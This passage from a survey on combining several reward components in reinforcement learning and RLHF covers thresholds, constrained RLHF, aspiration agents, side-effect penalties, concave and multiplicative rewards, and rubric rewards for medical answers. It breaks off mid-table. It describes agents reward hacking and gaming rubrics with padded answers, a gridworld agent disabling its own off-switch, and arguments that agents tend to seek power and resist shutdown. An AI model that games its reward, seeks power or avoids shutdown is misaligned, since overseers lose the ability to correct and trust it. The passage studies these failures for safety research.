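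Weights are needed again when the levels cannot all be met at once. With targets of 8 for A and 6 for B, the agent must fall short by 4 units in total. If the squared misses count equally, it ends up with 6 of A and 4 of B. If the squared miss on B counts nine times as much, it ends up with 4.4 of A and 5.6 of B.

A lexicographic threshold also makes the value of B change abruptly. Just below the threshold, no amount of A makes up for a little less B, while just above it, extra B matters only when A is tied. A small error in estimating B can therefore reverse the choice. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) had this kind of problem when they tested agents that chose actions by lexicographic rules. They reported that noisy value estimates interact badly with non-linear action selection.

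Thresholds also complicate learning because what an agent still needs depends on what it has already collected. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a plan's value into the reward for the next step and the value of what follows. With a threshold of 4 on the total, an agent that has collected 3 units of B needs only one more, but it can't tell this from its current surroundings alone. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the earlier methods as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, which sometimes fail even to reach the goal state. They propose several fixes and a different algorithm that optimises the policy directly.

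### Percentile thresholds

A designer can keep a threshold from depending on the score's units by setting it from observed scores. Suppose five reference answers score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and the designer sets the threshold at the median, 3. Multiplying every score by 60 raises the median to 180, and the same three answers pass. Squaring the scores or taking their logarithms doesn't change which answers pass either, because any rescaling that preserves the order moves the threshold along with the scores.

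This gives stronger protection than dividing by the standard deviation, because it covers curved scales and shifted zero points as well as changes of units. Like a cap, it also limits the influence of extreme scores. In the 10-unit example, if past runs spread B's effort evenly between 0 and 10, the 40th percentile of the recorded scores is 4m, which takes 4 units of effort to reach whatever m is.

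The protection is complete only if the reward depends solely on whether each score passes. A capped sum gives partial credit below the threshold, and the amount of credit still depends on the scale. Comparisons of average scores also depend on the scale. An action that yields 0 or 10 with equal chances averages 5 and beats a certain 4, but after a square-root rescaling it averages 1.6 and loses to 2. The threshold should also be one of the observed scores. If it is set halfway between observed scores of 1 and 9, it is 5, and a new answer that scores 6 passes. After squaring, the halfway point is 41, and the same answer fails with 36.

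A percentile shows how an answer ranks among other answers, not whether it meets anyone's needs. If every reference answer is unsafe, half of them still reach the median. If the designer recalculates the percentile for each new batch during training, the score needed to reach it rises as the model improves, so the component never counts as good enough. A fixed set of reference answers avoids this drift, but someone still has to decide which percentile is acceptable. Coarse scores also limit the choice of percentile. For example, if 90% of answers pass a pass-or-fail check, no threshold can pick out the top 5%.

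### Finding the levels by experiment

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the level at which each component stops being useful. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One component was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply. The other was a classifier's score for whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as informing or asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other measures of the text's quality and diversity.

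Moskovitz and colleagues first trained models on one component alone, without a penalty for moving away from the original model. The evaluation score rose with the component up to a value they call the proxy point, then fell. The components are correlated, so the best level for one depends on the other. They therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation scores across both components and took its highest point, which differed from the two separate proxy points. Models trained towards this joint point did better than models trained towards the separate ones.

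To hold the components at these levels, they made staying close to the original model the main objective and treated the levels as constraints. Training then maximises

closeness + λ₁(r₁ − θ₁) + λ₂(r₂ − θ₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the components' average scores, θ₁ and θ₂ are their levels, and the Lagrange multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ act as weights that change during training. When a component is below its level, its multiplier rises in proportion to the gap, and when it is above, the multiplier falls. If overshooting counts as a violation, the multiplier can become negative and push the score back down. If the level is only a minimum, the multiplier stops at zero.

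The designer doesn't have to choose these weights, and in the exact version of the method they also compensate for the unit factor. If METEOR's scores were 60 times larger, its level would be too, and its multiplier would settle at a sixtieth of the old value. In practice, Moskovitz and colleagues kept training stable by limiting the multipliers to between −1 and 1, or 0 and 1 for minimums. This limits how large a difference in scale the multipliers can compensate for.

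Both versions scored higher on the evaluation than a fixed weighted sum, with the two-sided version slightly ahead. With minimums only, the intent score drifted past its proxy point, which may explain why that version scored lower. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the weighted sum used the best weights from ten trial runs and finding the levels also took ten. When training ran three times as long as planned, the two-sided version was also more stable than the weighted sum, whose weights suited the original length. A third version, which maximised the weighted sum but capped each component at its level, did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

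The levels had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low gave faster early progress but a lower final score, and setting them 10% too high pushed the components past the point where they were useful. Moskovitz and colleagues also adjusted the levels within a single run, using a search method that tries nearby combinations and moves towards the better ones. This saved a lot of computation, but they caution that their first guesses had a fair chance of being good because the range of workable levels was small. All their methods need some access to the true measure of quality, which is expensive when it means asking people.

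Later work has adopted the constraint more readily than the combination of components. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes the method as a comparison, but with a single learned reward model, so there are no components to balance. A Lagrangian method also failed in 2026 tests where one component was much easier to earn than another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still treats over-optimised reward models as a central concern and recommends checking trained models against fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts instead of relying on a high reward.

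### Agents with aspirations

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works with colleagues on agents that don't maximise a task reward at all. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, a paper Heitzig co-wrote, give the agent an aspiration set, which is a range of acceptable combinations of several measured quantities. An instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most one euro each becomes the set of all combinations with

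oranges + apples = 10 and cost ≤ 10

The agent never combines oranges, apples and euros into one number. The shape of the set represents any trade-off between them, and the set can include quantities that people don't want more of.

The agent plans with a model of its environment. It uses a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities, to work out which average totals it can still reach from each situation. At each step it picks several candidate actions, gives each its own target, and chooses among them at random with probabilities that keep the overall average inside the set. The chosen action's target becomes the starting point for the next step. If the model is correct and the reference policies can reach the set, the average totals are guaranteed to fall inside it. The proof covers finite environments in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation.

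There are usually many policies that satisfy an aspiration, but often only one that maximises a reward. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to favour cautious actions, as judged by separate safety criteria. They contrast their design with quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the top few per cent of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected reward. Since a quantilizer uses only the ranking, stretching the reward scale doesn't change its behaviour. But the designer must still combine the components beforehand, because a quantilizer ranks actions by a single number.

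Aspirations don't remove the problem of units. The boundaries of the set are levels measured in particular units, so a designer who writes "4" for a quantity recorded in units ten times smaller than intended will set the boundary at 0.4 of the intended units.

### Can a modest goal still lead to extreme actions?

An agent can go to extremes to make sure it has met a threshold. Arbital's *Low impact* illustrates this with the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks keep pouring water into a full cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. Suppose that B in the 10-unit example equals y plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is 1 if B reaches 4. Seven units of effort succeed 99.87% of the time. An agent that maximises its chance of success still uses the remaining three, because they cut the risk of failure from about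 1 in 740 to about 1 in a billion.

If component A also has a threshold, that limits how much effort the agent spends making sure it meets B's, because this effort lowers its chance of meeting A's. But the agent still loses no reward by taking resources that no threshold protects.

One reply is to let the agent settle for less than certainty. If a 95% chance of reaching 4 is enough, B needs only about 5.6 units and the rest can go to A. Armstrong's 2011 essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considers such an agent, whose target is an expected total of nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure of having made ten, it has met its target and has no reason to keep counting them. Armstrong objects that an agent able to modify itself could easily reach the target by becoming a maximiser, since a target of nine paperclips doesn't rule out a plan that produces a trillion.

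Turner and Tadepalli (2022) make a more general argument about power, by which they mean staying operational and keeping options open. They proved that many decision procedures tend to favour power, as long as changing the goal can redirect the choice. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a post about the results, lists satisficers among the designs they cover, along with quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over plans. For example, suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on leaves ten others reachable. If three of the eleven are satisfactory, and we average over every way of choosing which three, an agent that picks a satisfactory outcome at random stays on ten times out of eleven. This average treats all goals alike, but a designer doesn't choose goals at random. A threshold that only shutting down or another harmless outcome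 can meet would avoid the problem.

Another response is to limit side effects explicitly. Arbital describes a low-impact agent as one that would fill the cauldron while disturbing as little else as possible, and Vamplew and colleagues (2021) treat impact as a separate component. The designer then needs a measure of impact and an acceptable level of it, both of which are again unknown.

Aspirations on averages avoid the broomstick problem in a different way. An agent whose average B is already in the acceptable range gains nothing from greater certainty, and producing more may take it outside the range. But the earlier coin toss between ten units of A and ten of B would also meet an aspiration of 5 units of each component on average. The safety criteria have to exclude such policies, and Dima and colleagues describe these criteria as heuristic. An agent that has met its aspiration also has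 no incentive to strip resources from components left out of the set, unlike the maximiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but the aspiration doesn't protect those components either.

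## What happened when simulated agents were given wrongly scaled rewards?

A reward for finishing a task usually leaves out most of what can go wrong along the way. A cleaning robot that earns points for a tidy floor loses none for breaking a vase. A common remedy is to measure how much the agent disturbs its surroundings and subtract a penalty:

task reward − λ × penalty

The weight λ, which sets the trade-off between the task and safety, is also unknown. The agent ignores the penalty if λ is too small and does nothing useful if λ is too large. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes the first results with such penalties as promising for some kinds of side effect, but with important challenges unsolved. The experiments below use small simulated worlds, where researchers know the best behaviour and can deliberately change a reward's scale.

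### Setting the weight on a side-effect penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation. It measures a side effect by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each one the agent learns a Q-value, the total reward it could still collect if it took a given action and then acted as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes compared with doing nothing:

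penalty = |Q₁(action) − Q₁(nothing)| + … + |Qₙ(action) − Qₙ(nothing)|

Pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, changes many of these values. The agent then maximises

task reward − λ × penalty / scale

where the scale is the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing. Dividing by it cancels the penalty's units, as normalising does in GDPO, but the zero point still matters. Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards leaves the penalty unchanged but raises the scale, so side effects count for less. Dividing by the penalty of some mild action instead, which the method also allows, avoids this.

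The task reward keeps its original units, so the effect of λ depends on the scale of that reward. Turner and colleagues proved that if a designer multiplies the task reward by some number, multiplying λ by the same number preserves the best policy. If the designer sets the reward for reaching the goal to 100 instead of 1 but leaves λ at 0.67, the agent behaves as it would have with a goal reward of 1 and λ at 0.0067.

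The researchers tested the method in five small grids. In most of them, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, and the researchers deducted 2 from its final score if it caused a particular side effect on the way, such as bumping into a person. The agent did not observe this deduction. There was a sharp upper limit on λ because reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary reward. All the Q-values then drop to zero, the penalty equals the scale, and the goal is worth 1 − λ. The agent therefore never finished when λ was above 1, and when λ was small it began to push the crate into the corner again.

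Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This approaches the unknown exchange rate from the safe side, but it works only if useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour. In one grid, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its own off-switch. A version of the method that looked one step ahead left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but at those values agents in other grids did not finish their tasks, so no single λ suited that version in every grid. A version that planned nine steps ahead got the best outcome in all five grids with λ at 0.67.

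Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which coloured cells live and die by fixed rules. SafeLife has billions of possible states, while the earlier grids had dozens. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. They tuned their settings on one task and then used them on all four. On the tuning task, the agent's side effects were 28% of those caused by an agent trained without a penalty. On the other three tasks, they were 39%, 63% and about 75%. The agent earned less reward than the unpenalised one on only one task.

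They also varied the final weight on the tuning task from 0.1, the default, to 5. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Raising the weight by a factor of at most 50 was therefore enough to turn a useful agent into a motionless one. Confusing hours with minutes would produce a larger error, a factor of 60.

### Gridworlds with a hidden score

Another approach keeps estimates for the task and for safety separate until the agent chooses an action. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* tested agents that learned both estimates and combined them with lexicographic rules. For each test world, the researchers wrote a performance score that describes the behaviour they really wanted. The agent never receives this score, so it can't learn to maximise it directly.

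*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) reused four of these worlds. In each, the task reward subtracts 1 per step and adds 50 in total for success. The safety reward subtracts 1 for a disturbance, such as an open door. The hidden score is the task reward minus a much larger penalty for damage that remains at the end.

| World | Task | Tempting shortcut | Hidden penalty |
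|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | Deliver two bottles | Carry both at once and risk breaking one | 50 per bottle on the ground |
| UnbreakableBottles | Deliver two bottles | The same, but the agent can pick up a dropped bottle | 50 per bottle on the ground |
| Sokoban | Get past a box to a goal | Push the box into a corner for good | 25 per wall the box touches |
| Doors | Reach a goal | Leave the doors open | 10 per open door |

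The main rule from the earlier work puts safety first up to a threshold and then maximises the task reward. An agent using it behaved optimally in all four worlds after training, but sometimes froze during training. An agent holding two bottles had a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile between the source and the destination. It couldn't put one down, and every step forward carried a risk that the safety threshold ruled out. It lost a point of task reward for each step it stood still, but under this rule task reward has no effect while safety is in question. Under a weighted sum, the lost points would eventually have outweighed the risk. The freezing faded only as the agent explored less and stopped getting into this position.

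### Rescaling the task and safety rewards

Smith and colleagues wanted a rule that keeps the caution of a threshold without the abrupt change at one level. Their best candidate, split-function exp-log loss aversion or SFELLA, transforms each component and adds the results:

- ln(x + 1) if x is above zero
- 1 − e⁻ˣ if x is zero or below

The rule gives gains diminishing returns and penalizes losses more steeply as they grow. If one component falls to −0.1, a gain of 0.11 in another offsets it, but a fall to −1 requires a gain of 4.6, and a fall to −3 requires about 190 million. The rule therefore acts like a plain sum for small numbers and almost like a ban on moderately large losses, so its behavior depends heavily on the units. Smith and colleagues designed it for scores between about −3 and 3, but the task rewards in these worlds go up to 50.

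Agents trained for 5,000 episodes in each world, and every experiment was repeated 100 times. Either the task reward or the safety reward was then multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, which gave 16 rescaled cases for each reward. The main measure was the hidden score averaged over training, so agents scored higher if they learned quickly and lower if they made mistakes during training.

With the original rewards, SFELLA averaged 6.5 in BreakableBottles, compared with 1.8 for the threshold rule and 1.5 for an equally weighted sum. It also scored slightly higher than the threshold rule in Doors and UnbreakableBottles, but far lower in Sokoban (−10.3 compared with 10.8).

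Smith and colleagues predicted that SFELLA's advantage would be greatest when the safety reward changed scale, because a threshold suits only one scale. They acknowledge that the results went against this prediction. They report that SFELLA did better than the threshold rule in five of the 16 cases with a rescaled safety reward and worse in two, but the significance marks in their results table show six better and two worse. By the same marks, the plain sum had a slightly better record.

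| Rescaled component | Rule | Better than the threshold rule | Worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | SFELLA | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Safety | Plain sum | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Task | SFELLA | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Task | Plain sum | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The abstract nevertheless claims "relative robustness improvements against changes in objective scale" for SFELLA. The improvement appeared mainly when the task reward was inflated. With a task reward 10 or 100 times too large, SFELLA beat the threshold rule in six of eight cases, while the plain sum lost to the threshold rule in six of eight. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), claims only faster learning in BreakableBottles.

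The agent's final behaviour in Doors shows why the direction of the error matters. An agent that scored 43 closed the doors behind it, and one that scored 25 left both open.

| Rewards | Plain sum | SFELLA | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 43 | 43 |
| Task × 100 | 25 | 43 | 43 |
| Safety × 10 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Safety × 0.1 | 25 | 43 | 25 |
| Safety × 0.01 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A short calculation reproduces the first two columns. Leaving the doors open earns 45 on the task and −1 on safety, while closing them takes two more moves and earns 43 and 0. The plain sum is therefore higher with the doors open, 44 to 43. Under SFELLA, the two extra task points add only 0.04, because ln 46 and ln 44 are close, while the safety loss subtracts 1.72, so the agent closes the doors. Multiplying the task reward by 100 barely changes the gap between the logarithms, so the agent still closes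 them. Multiplying the safety reward by 0.01 shrinks the safety loss to 0.01, which is less than the 0.04 gained by saving two moves, so the agent leaves the doors open.

For a plain sum, recording the task reward 100 times too large has the same effect as recording safety 100 times too small. Under SFELLA the two errors have different effects, and it protects only against the first. The threshold rule protected against the first error even better. It uses the task reward only to choose among options that are safe enough, so its final scores hardly changed in any of the four worlds when that reward was rescaled. SFELLA's advantage over the threshold rule came mostly from learning faster. When safety was recorded 100 times too small, all three rules produced harmful behaviour in Doors, Sokoban and BreakableBottles.

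The Doors scores also depend on the hidden penalty of 10 per door. With a penalty below 1, leaving the doors open would have been the best behaviour, and the plain sum would have been right. The experiment can show what each rule does with a given pair of rewards, but the researchers chose the relative weight that determines which behaviour is better.

SFELLA failed most clearly in Sokoban. The harmful shortcut there scores −4 and the safe route scores 40, but SFELLA averaged only 4.4 after training with the original rewards. If every run ended in one of the two, the agent took the safe route in only about one in five. Multiplying the safety reward by 10 raised the average to 40. Smith and colleagues suggest that this world may require an agent to get safety right before pursuing the task, as the threshold rule does.

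Another of their candidates failed because it assumed that safety scores are never positive. It left the task reward unchanged and replaced each safety score x with −x². But these worlds record changes in safety, so closing an open door scores +1. The rule turned that score into −1, penalizing the repair as much as the damage, and it did about as well as a plain sum.

Smith and colleagues rounded one component's estimates before applying the formula to find out why SFELLA learned faster than the threshold rule in BreakableBottles. Rounding the safety estimates to the nearest whole number lowered the average from about 6.6 to 4.1, and rounding them to the nearest 100 lowered it to 1.4, about the level of the plain sum. Rounding the task estimates to the nearest 100 lowered it to −40, because a task worth less than 50 then counts as zero. These results support their view that SFELLA gains from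 giving some credit for every small improvement. They are weaker evidence about thresholds, because coarse rounding removes information that a well-placed threshold keeps.

Smith and colleagues propose rescaling each component so that its average distance from zero is 1, but they did not test this. Unlike ordinary standardisation, this rescaling would leave the zero point where it is, which matters for a rule that treats gains and losses differently. Like dividing by the standard deviation, it would correct the unit factor but not the exchange rate.

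### Food, drink and gold

The worlds described so far end when the agent finishes its task. In 2020, Matthias Rolf designed one that never ends, in which an agent has to keep itself supplied with food and drink. Smith and colleagues reproduced it with three tiles in a row, a food tile and a drink tile with a gap tile between them. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. Each step on the gap tile removes 0.001 of both.

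With a plain sum, the agent gets 0.01 per step on the food tile, 0.002 on the drink tile and −0.002 in the gap. The best plan is then to stay on the food tile forever, although after 1,000 steps the agent would be 90 units short of drink. In the experiment, the agent with a plain sum did settle on a single resource.

Rolf's rule, MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials), replaces each total x with −e⁻ˣ and adds the results, so a growing shortage quickly outweighs any surplus. As with thresholds, the agent must also track roughly how much of each resource it has collected lately. Over the last 5,000 of 20,000 steps, the MORE agent spent 56% of its time on drink, 11% on food and 33% crossing the gap, and both totals rose slightly. SFELLA behaved almost identically.

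MORE's two gains are balanced but small in total. They add up to about 0.0015 per step, 15% of the plain sum an agent would get by staying on the food tile.

Smith and colleagues then added a gold tile. Standing on it drained food and drink, but gold never ran down once collected. They repeatedly doubled the value of a step on the tile, from 0.1 to 1.6, with ten runs at each value. The MORE agent visited the tile most often when a step was worth between 0.2 and 0.4, and less often as gold became more valuable. At 1.6, it spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps there, while the SFELLA agent spent 258 and let its food and drink fall slightly lower.

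MORE visits the gold tile less often because −e⁻ˣ never rises above zero. The first unit of gold raises the score by 0.63, but a unit added to a total of 5 raises it by less than 0.005. A richer tile brings the agent to this plateau in fewer visits, after which the loss of food and drink determines whether it visits again. The saturating function in the 10-unit example likewise gave B less effort when its recorded values were far too high. The plateau limits the damage if the value of gold has risen only because someone changed the units, but the agent misses most of the benefit if gold really has become 16 times as valuable.

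SFELLA's visits rose with the value of gold but had almost stopped rising by 1.6. Smith and colleagues suspect they would eventually fall too. Judging by the formula, they would probably level off instead. After N visits to a tile worth v each, the slope of the logarithm makes the next visit worth about v/(1 + vN), which keeps rising towards 1/N as v grows.

### When the learning method causes the failure

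An agent that behaves badly under a non-linear rule may have learned the wrong thing from the right rule. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a choice between two actions whose outcomes have three components. They score each outcome as twice the first component minus the product of the other two. The first action yields either (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal chances, and each is worth 14 − 5 = 9. The second always yields (8, −3, −3), worth 16 − 9 = 7, so the first action is always better.

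But the agent stores only the average of each component. For the first action, this is (7, −3, −3), which scores 5 under the rule, so the agent picks the second action. The researchers ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination of settings. At learning rates up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Only very high learning rates, which make the agent rely mostly on its latest experience, sometimes avoided the error, and Vamplew and colleagues doubt that such rates would work in more complex random worlds.

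The same mistake can happen in a world without randomness. Suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms. One room offers both outcomes worth 9, and the other offers the outcome worth 7. The two options in the first room tie, so a standard agent picks between them at random. When it later judges that room from outside, it averages the two outcomes, scores the average at 5 and goes to the other room. Always breaking ties the same way reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A weighted sum avoids it, because the average of two outcomes with equal sums has the same sum.

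## Do concave and conjunctive rewards work better in training language models?

Wang and colleagues derived a conjunctive reward for language models in 2024 by starting from the answers they wanted. A model trained for helpfulness should answer as the original model does, but favour answers that people would judge to be good. Training with a KL penalty of strength γ leads, if it runs to the optimum, to a model that gives each answer with a probability proportional to

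original probability × exp(reward/γ)

With γ = 1, the model they wanted gives each answer with a probability proportional to

original probability × p(good)

where p(good) is the chance that the answer is good. The two expressions match when the reward is log p(good).

To calculate this chance, they count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model that probability is σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The reward is therefore

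log σ(r − r_ref)

Subtracting the reference score gives this log-sigmoid reward the meaningful zero point that raw Bradley-Terry scores lack.

When there are several properties, the aim is an answer that is good on all of them. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgement on each property is independent of the judgements on the others. The chance that the answer is good on every property is then the product of the separate chances, and its logarithm is a sum:

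log σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂_ref) + …

This is a log-sum of probabilities. The independence assumption would fail if, for example, annotators who found an answer harmful also marked it down for helpfulness.

In their example, one answer has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. A raw Bradley-Terry score, measured from the reference, is the logarithm of the odds. The odds are 9 and 9 for the balanced answer and about 0.82 and 99 for the lopsided one. Both pairs multiply to 81, so the summed raw rewards are equal. The summed log-sigmoid rewards are the logarithms of the products of the probabilities, which are 0.81 and about 0.45, so training with γ = 1 favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

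The reward is also concave in each component. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, though a person would hardly notice the difference between the answers. Training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies it by 1.01.

### Choosing the reference point

The reference works as a soft threshold. Each extra point of score adds almost a full point of reward far below the reference and almost nothing far above it. When training for helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from the original model and set the reference at the 85th percentile of their scores, a level that is good but within reach. For harmlessness, they set the reference using variations of "I can't answer that".

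They chose lower references when they combined the two properties, because a model that must satisfy both is less likely to reach the flat part of the curve too soon. To pick the best of several sampled answers, they used the original model's medians as both references. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile, since the best plain weighted sum had also given helpfulness more weight. The references therefore act as weights, because lowering one makes its component saturate earlier and leaves more of the training pressure for the other.

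Because the reference is a percentile, an error in the scores' units doesn't change which answers reach it, but it does change the slope on either side. With correct units, the reward rises by 0.88 per point for an answer 2 points below the reference and by 0.12 per point for one 2 points above. If the scores are recorded ten times too large, the same improvement adds 10 below the reference and almost nothing above it, so the component acts like a strict minimum requirement. If they are ten times too small, it adds about 0.05 on both sides, and the component acts like an ordinary term with a small weight. The log-sigmoid reward therefore still depends on the Bradley-Terry scale, which measures how far annotators agree.

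Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored the answers with a larger reward model not used in training, and counted an answer as a win if it beat the original model's median on both properties. The summed log-sigmoid rewards won more often than the best weighted sum of raw rewards at every level of KL divergence. They also won more often when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 sampled answers instead of training the model. There is little reward hacking in that setting, so Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the conjunctive effect. With training, the gap grew as the model moved further from the original, where raw rewards led to more hacking.

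The gain required both subtracting the reference and applying the log-sigmoid. In tests on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid with the reference fixed at zero did worse than the raw reward. One limitation is that the test for combined rewards counted an answer as a success only if it was good on both properties, which the conjunctive reward is designed to encourage and the weighted sum is not.

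*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) supports the concave part of the method. Capping the reward reduced hacking, and S-shaped rewards centred on a reference led to higher win rates than uncentred ones. *RVPO* (2026) normalises each component as GDPO does, then combines them with a soft minimum instead of an average. This work does not settle what happens when one component is much easier to earn than the others. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) found that both log-sigmoid rewards and plain sums failed in that case.

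### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI introduced a conjunctive reward with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement, which judges the answer instead of the request. For each safety-related prompt, one reward model scores the answer's helpfulness h and another its safety s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

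h × s

A response that severely or definitely breaches the content policy scores 0 for safety, so it earns no reward however helpful it is. Borderline breaches get intermediate scores. A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

The fixed scales give both scores a deliberately chosen zero point, which is needed for multiplying them. But the intermediate scores still imply an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 earns the same reward as a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5.

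Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained on refusals and one on safe completions. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

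Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, agreed with the automated graders on the general pattern.

| Comparison | Share of answers rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, controlled pair | 87% | 30% |
| Safe completions, controlled pair | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. o3 and GPT-5 differ in many ways, including their architecture and data. The models in the controlled pair share those, but one was trained with the whole safe-completion method, which includes both the new reward and new example answers that teach three kinds of response instead of two. No version was trained on a weighted sum of the same two scores.

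The credit for indirect help may matter more than multiplying the scores. Suppose dangerous instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with safe alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. The product ranks the refusal with alternatives first, but so does an equally weighted sum, which gives it 1.6, compared with 1.1 for the bare refusal and 1 for the dangerous instructions. The two rules can disagree when answers are partly helpful and partly safe. An answer scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety beats one scoring 0.55 and 0.6 under the sum (1.2 to 1.15) but loses under the product (0.27 to 0.33).

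*Self-Harmony* (2025) comes closer to a clean test. It compared two training runs on mathematics with otherwise identical settings, one using a reward that multiplied its components and the other using a weighted sum whose weights gave each component the same proportional influence. Final performance was similar, though the multiplied reward was slightly faster early on. Multiplying may therefore add little when a designer already knows good weights.

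Developers also use conjunctive rules with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that a judge model applies to an answer. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards for training a model to follow instructions. Rewarding only answers that met every criterion led to a score of 58.1, rewarding the fraction of criteria met led to 53.6, and averaging the two rewards led to 55.7. As the researchers point out, the benchmark also gives credit only for meeting every criterion, so the result mainly favours training on the standard used in the test. *CARE* (2026) limits the strict rule to a few criteria. It multiplies an ordinary rubric score by pass-or-fail checks for known tricks, so failing any check reduces the reward to zero.

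### A rubric score that rose while answers got worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the most detailed comparison of combination rules for rubrics, trained the small open model Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions. The usual reward adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, so an answer that misses the decisive advice can make up the points by meeting easier criteria.

The results were scored on coverage and appropriateness, both using HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Coverage is a weighted sum over detailed criteria for each conversation, much like the training reward. Appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on the summed rubric raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

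The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the original model's. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was against making an emergency referral too wordy to be clear.

The researchers could see the incentive for this before training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase caused.

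The ProRubric method sorts the criteria into two to five groups that correspond to stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. In one example about a car accident, 32 criteria become four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, tests to expect and clear communication. A language model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause naming something that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care.

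Grouping criteria changes how much each one adds to the reward. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria. Under a sum, meeting one more always adds 0.05. In a group of five that must all hold, meeting one adds, on average, 0.25 times the chance that the other four hold. If each of those four holds independently with a probability of 0.9, that is 0.16. If one of them is instead a hard medical decision that the model gets right only 10% of the time, it falls to 0.02, so meeting the easy criteria adds little until the model gets the decision right.

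The researchers trained several other versions to find out which change mattered. All figures in the table are averages over three training runs, except those for the original model.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
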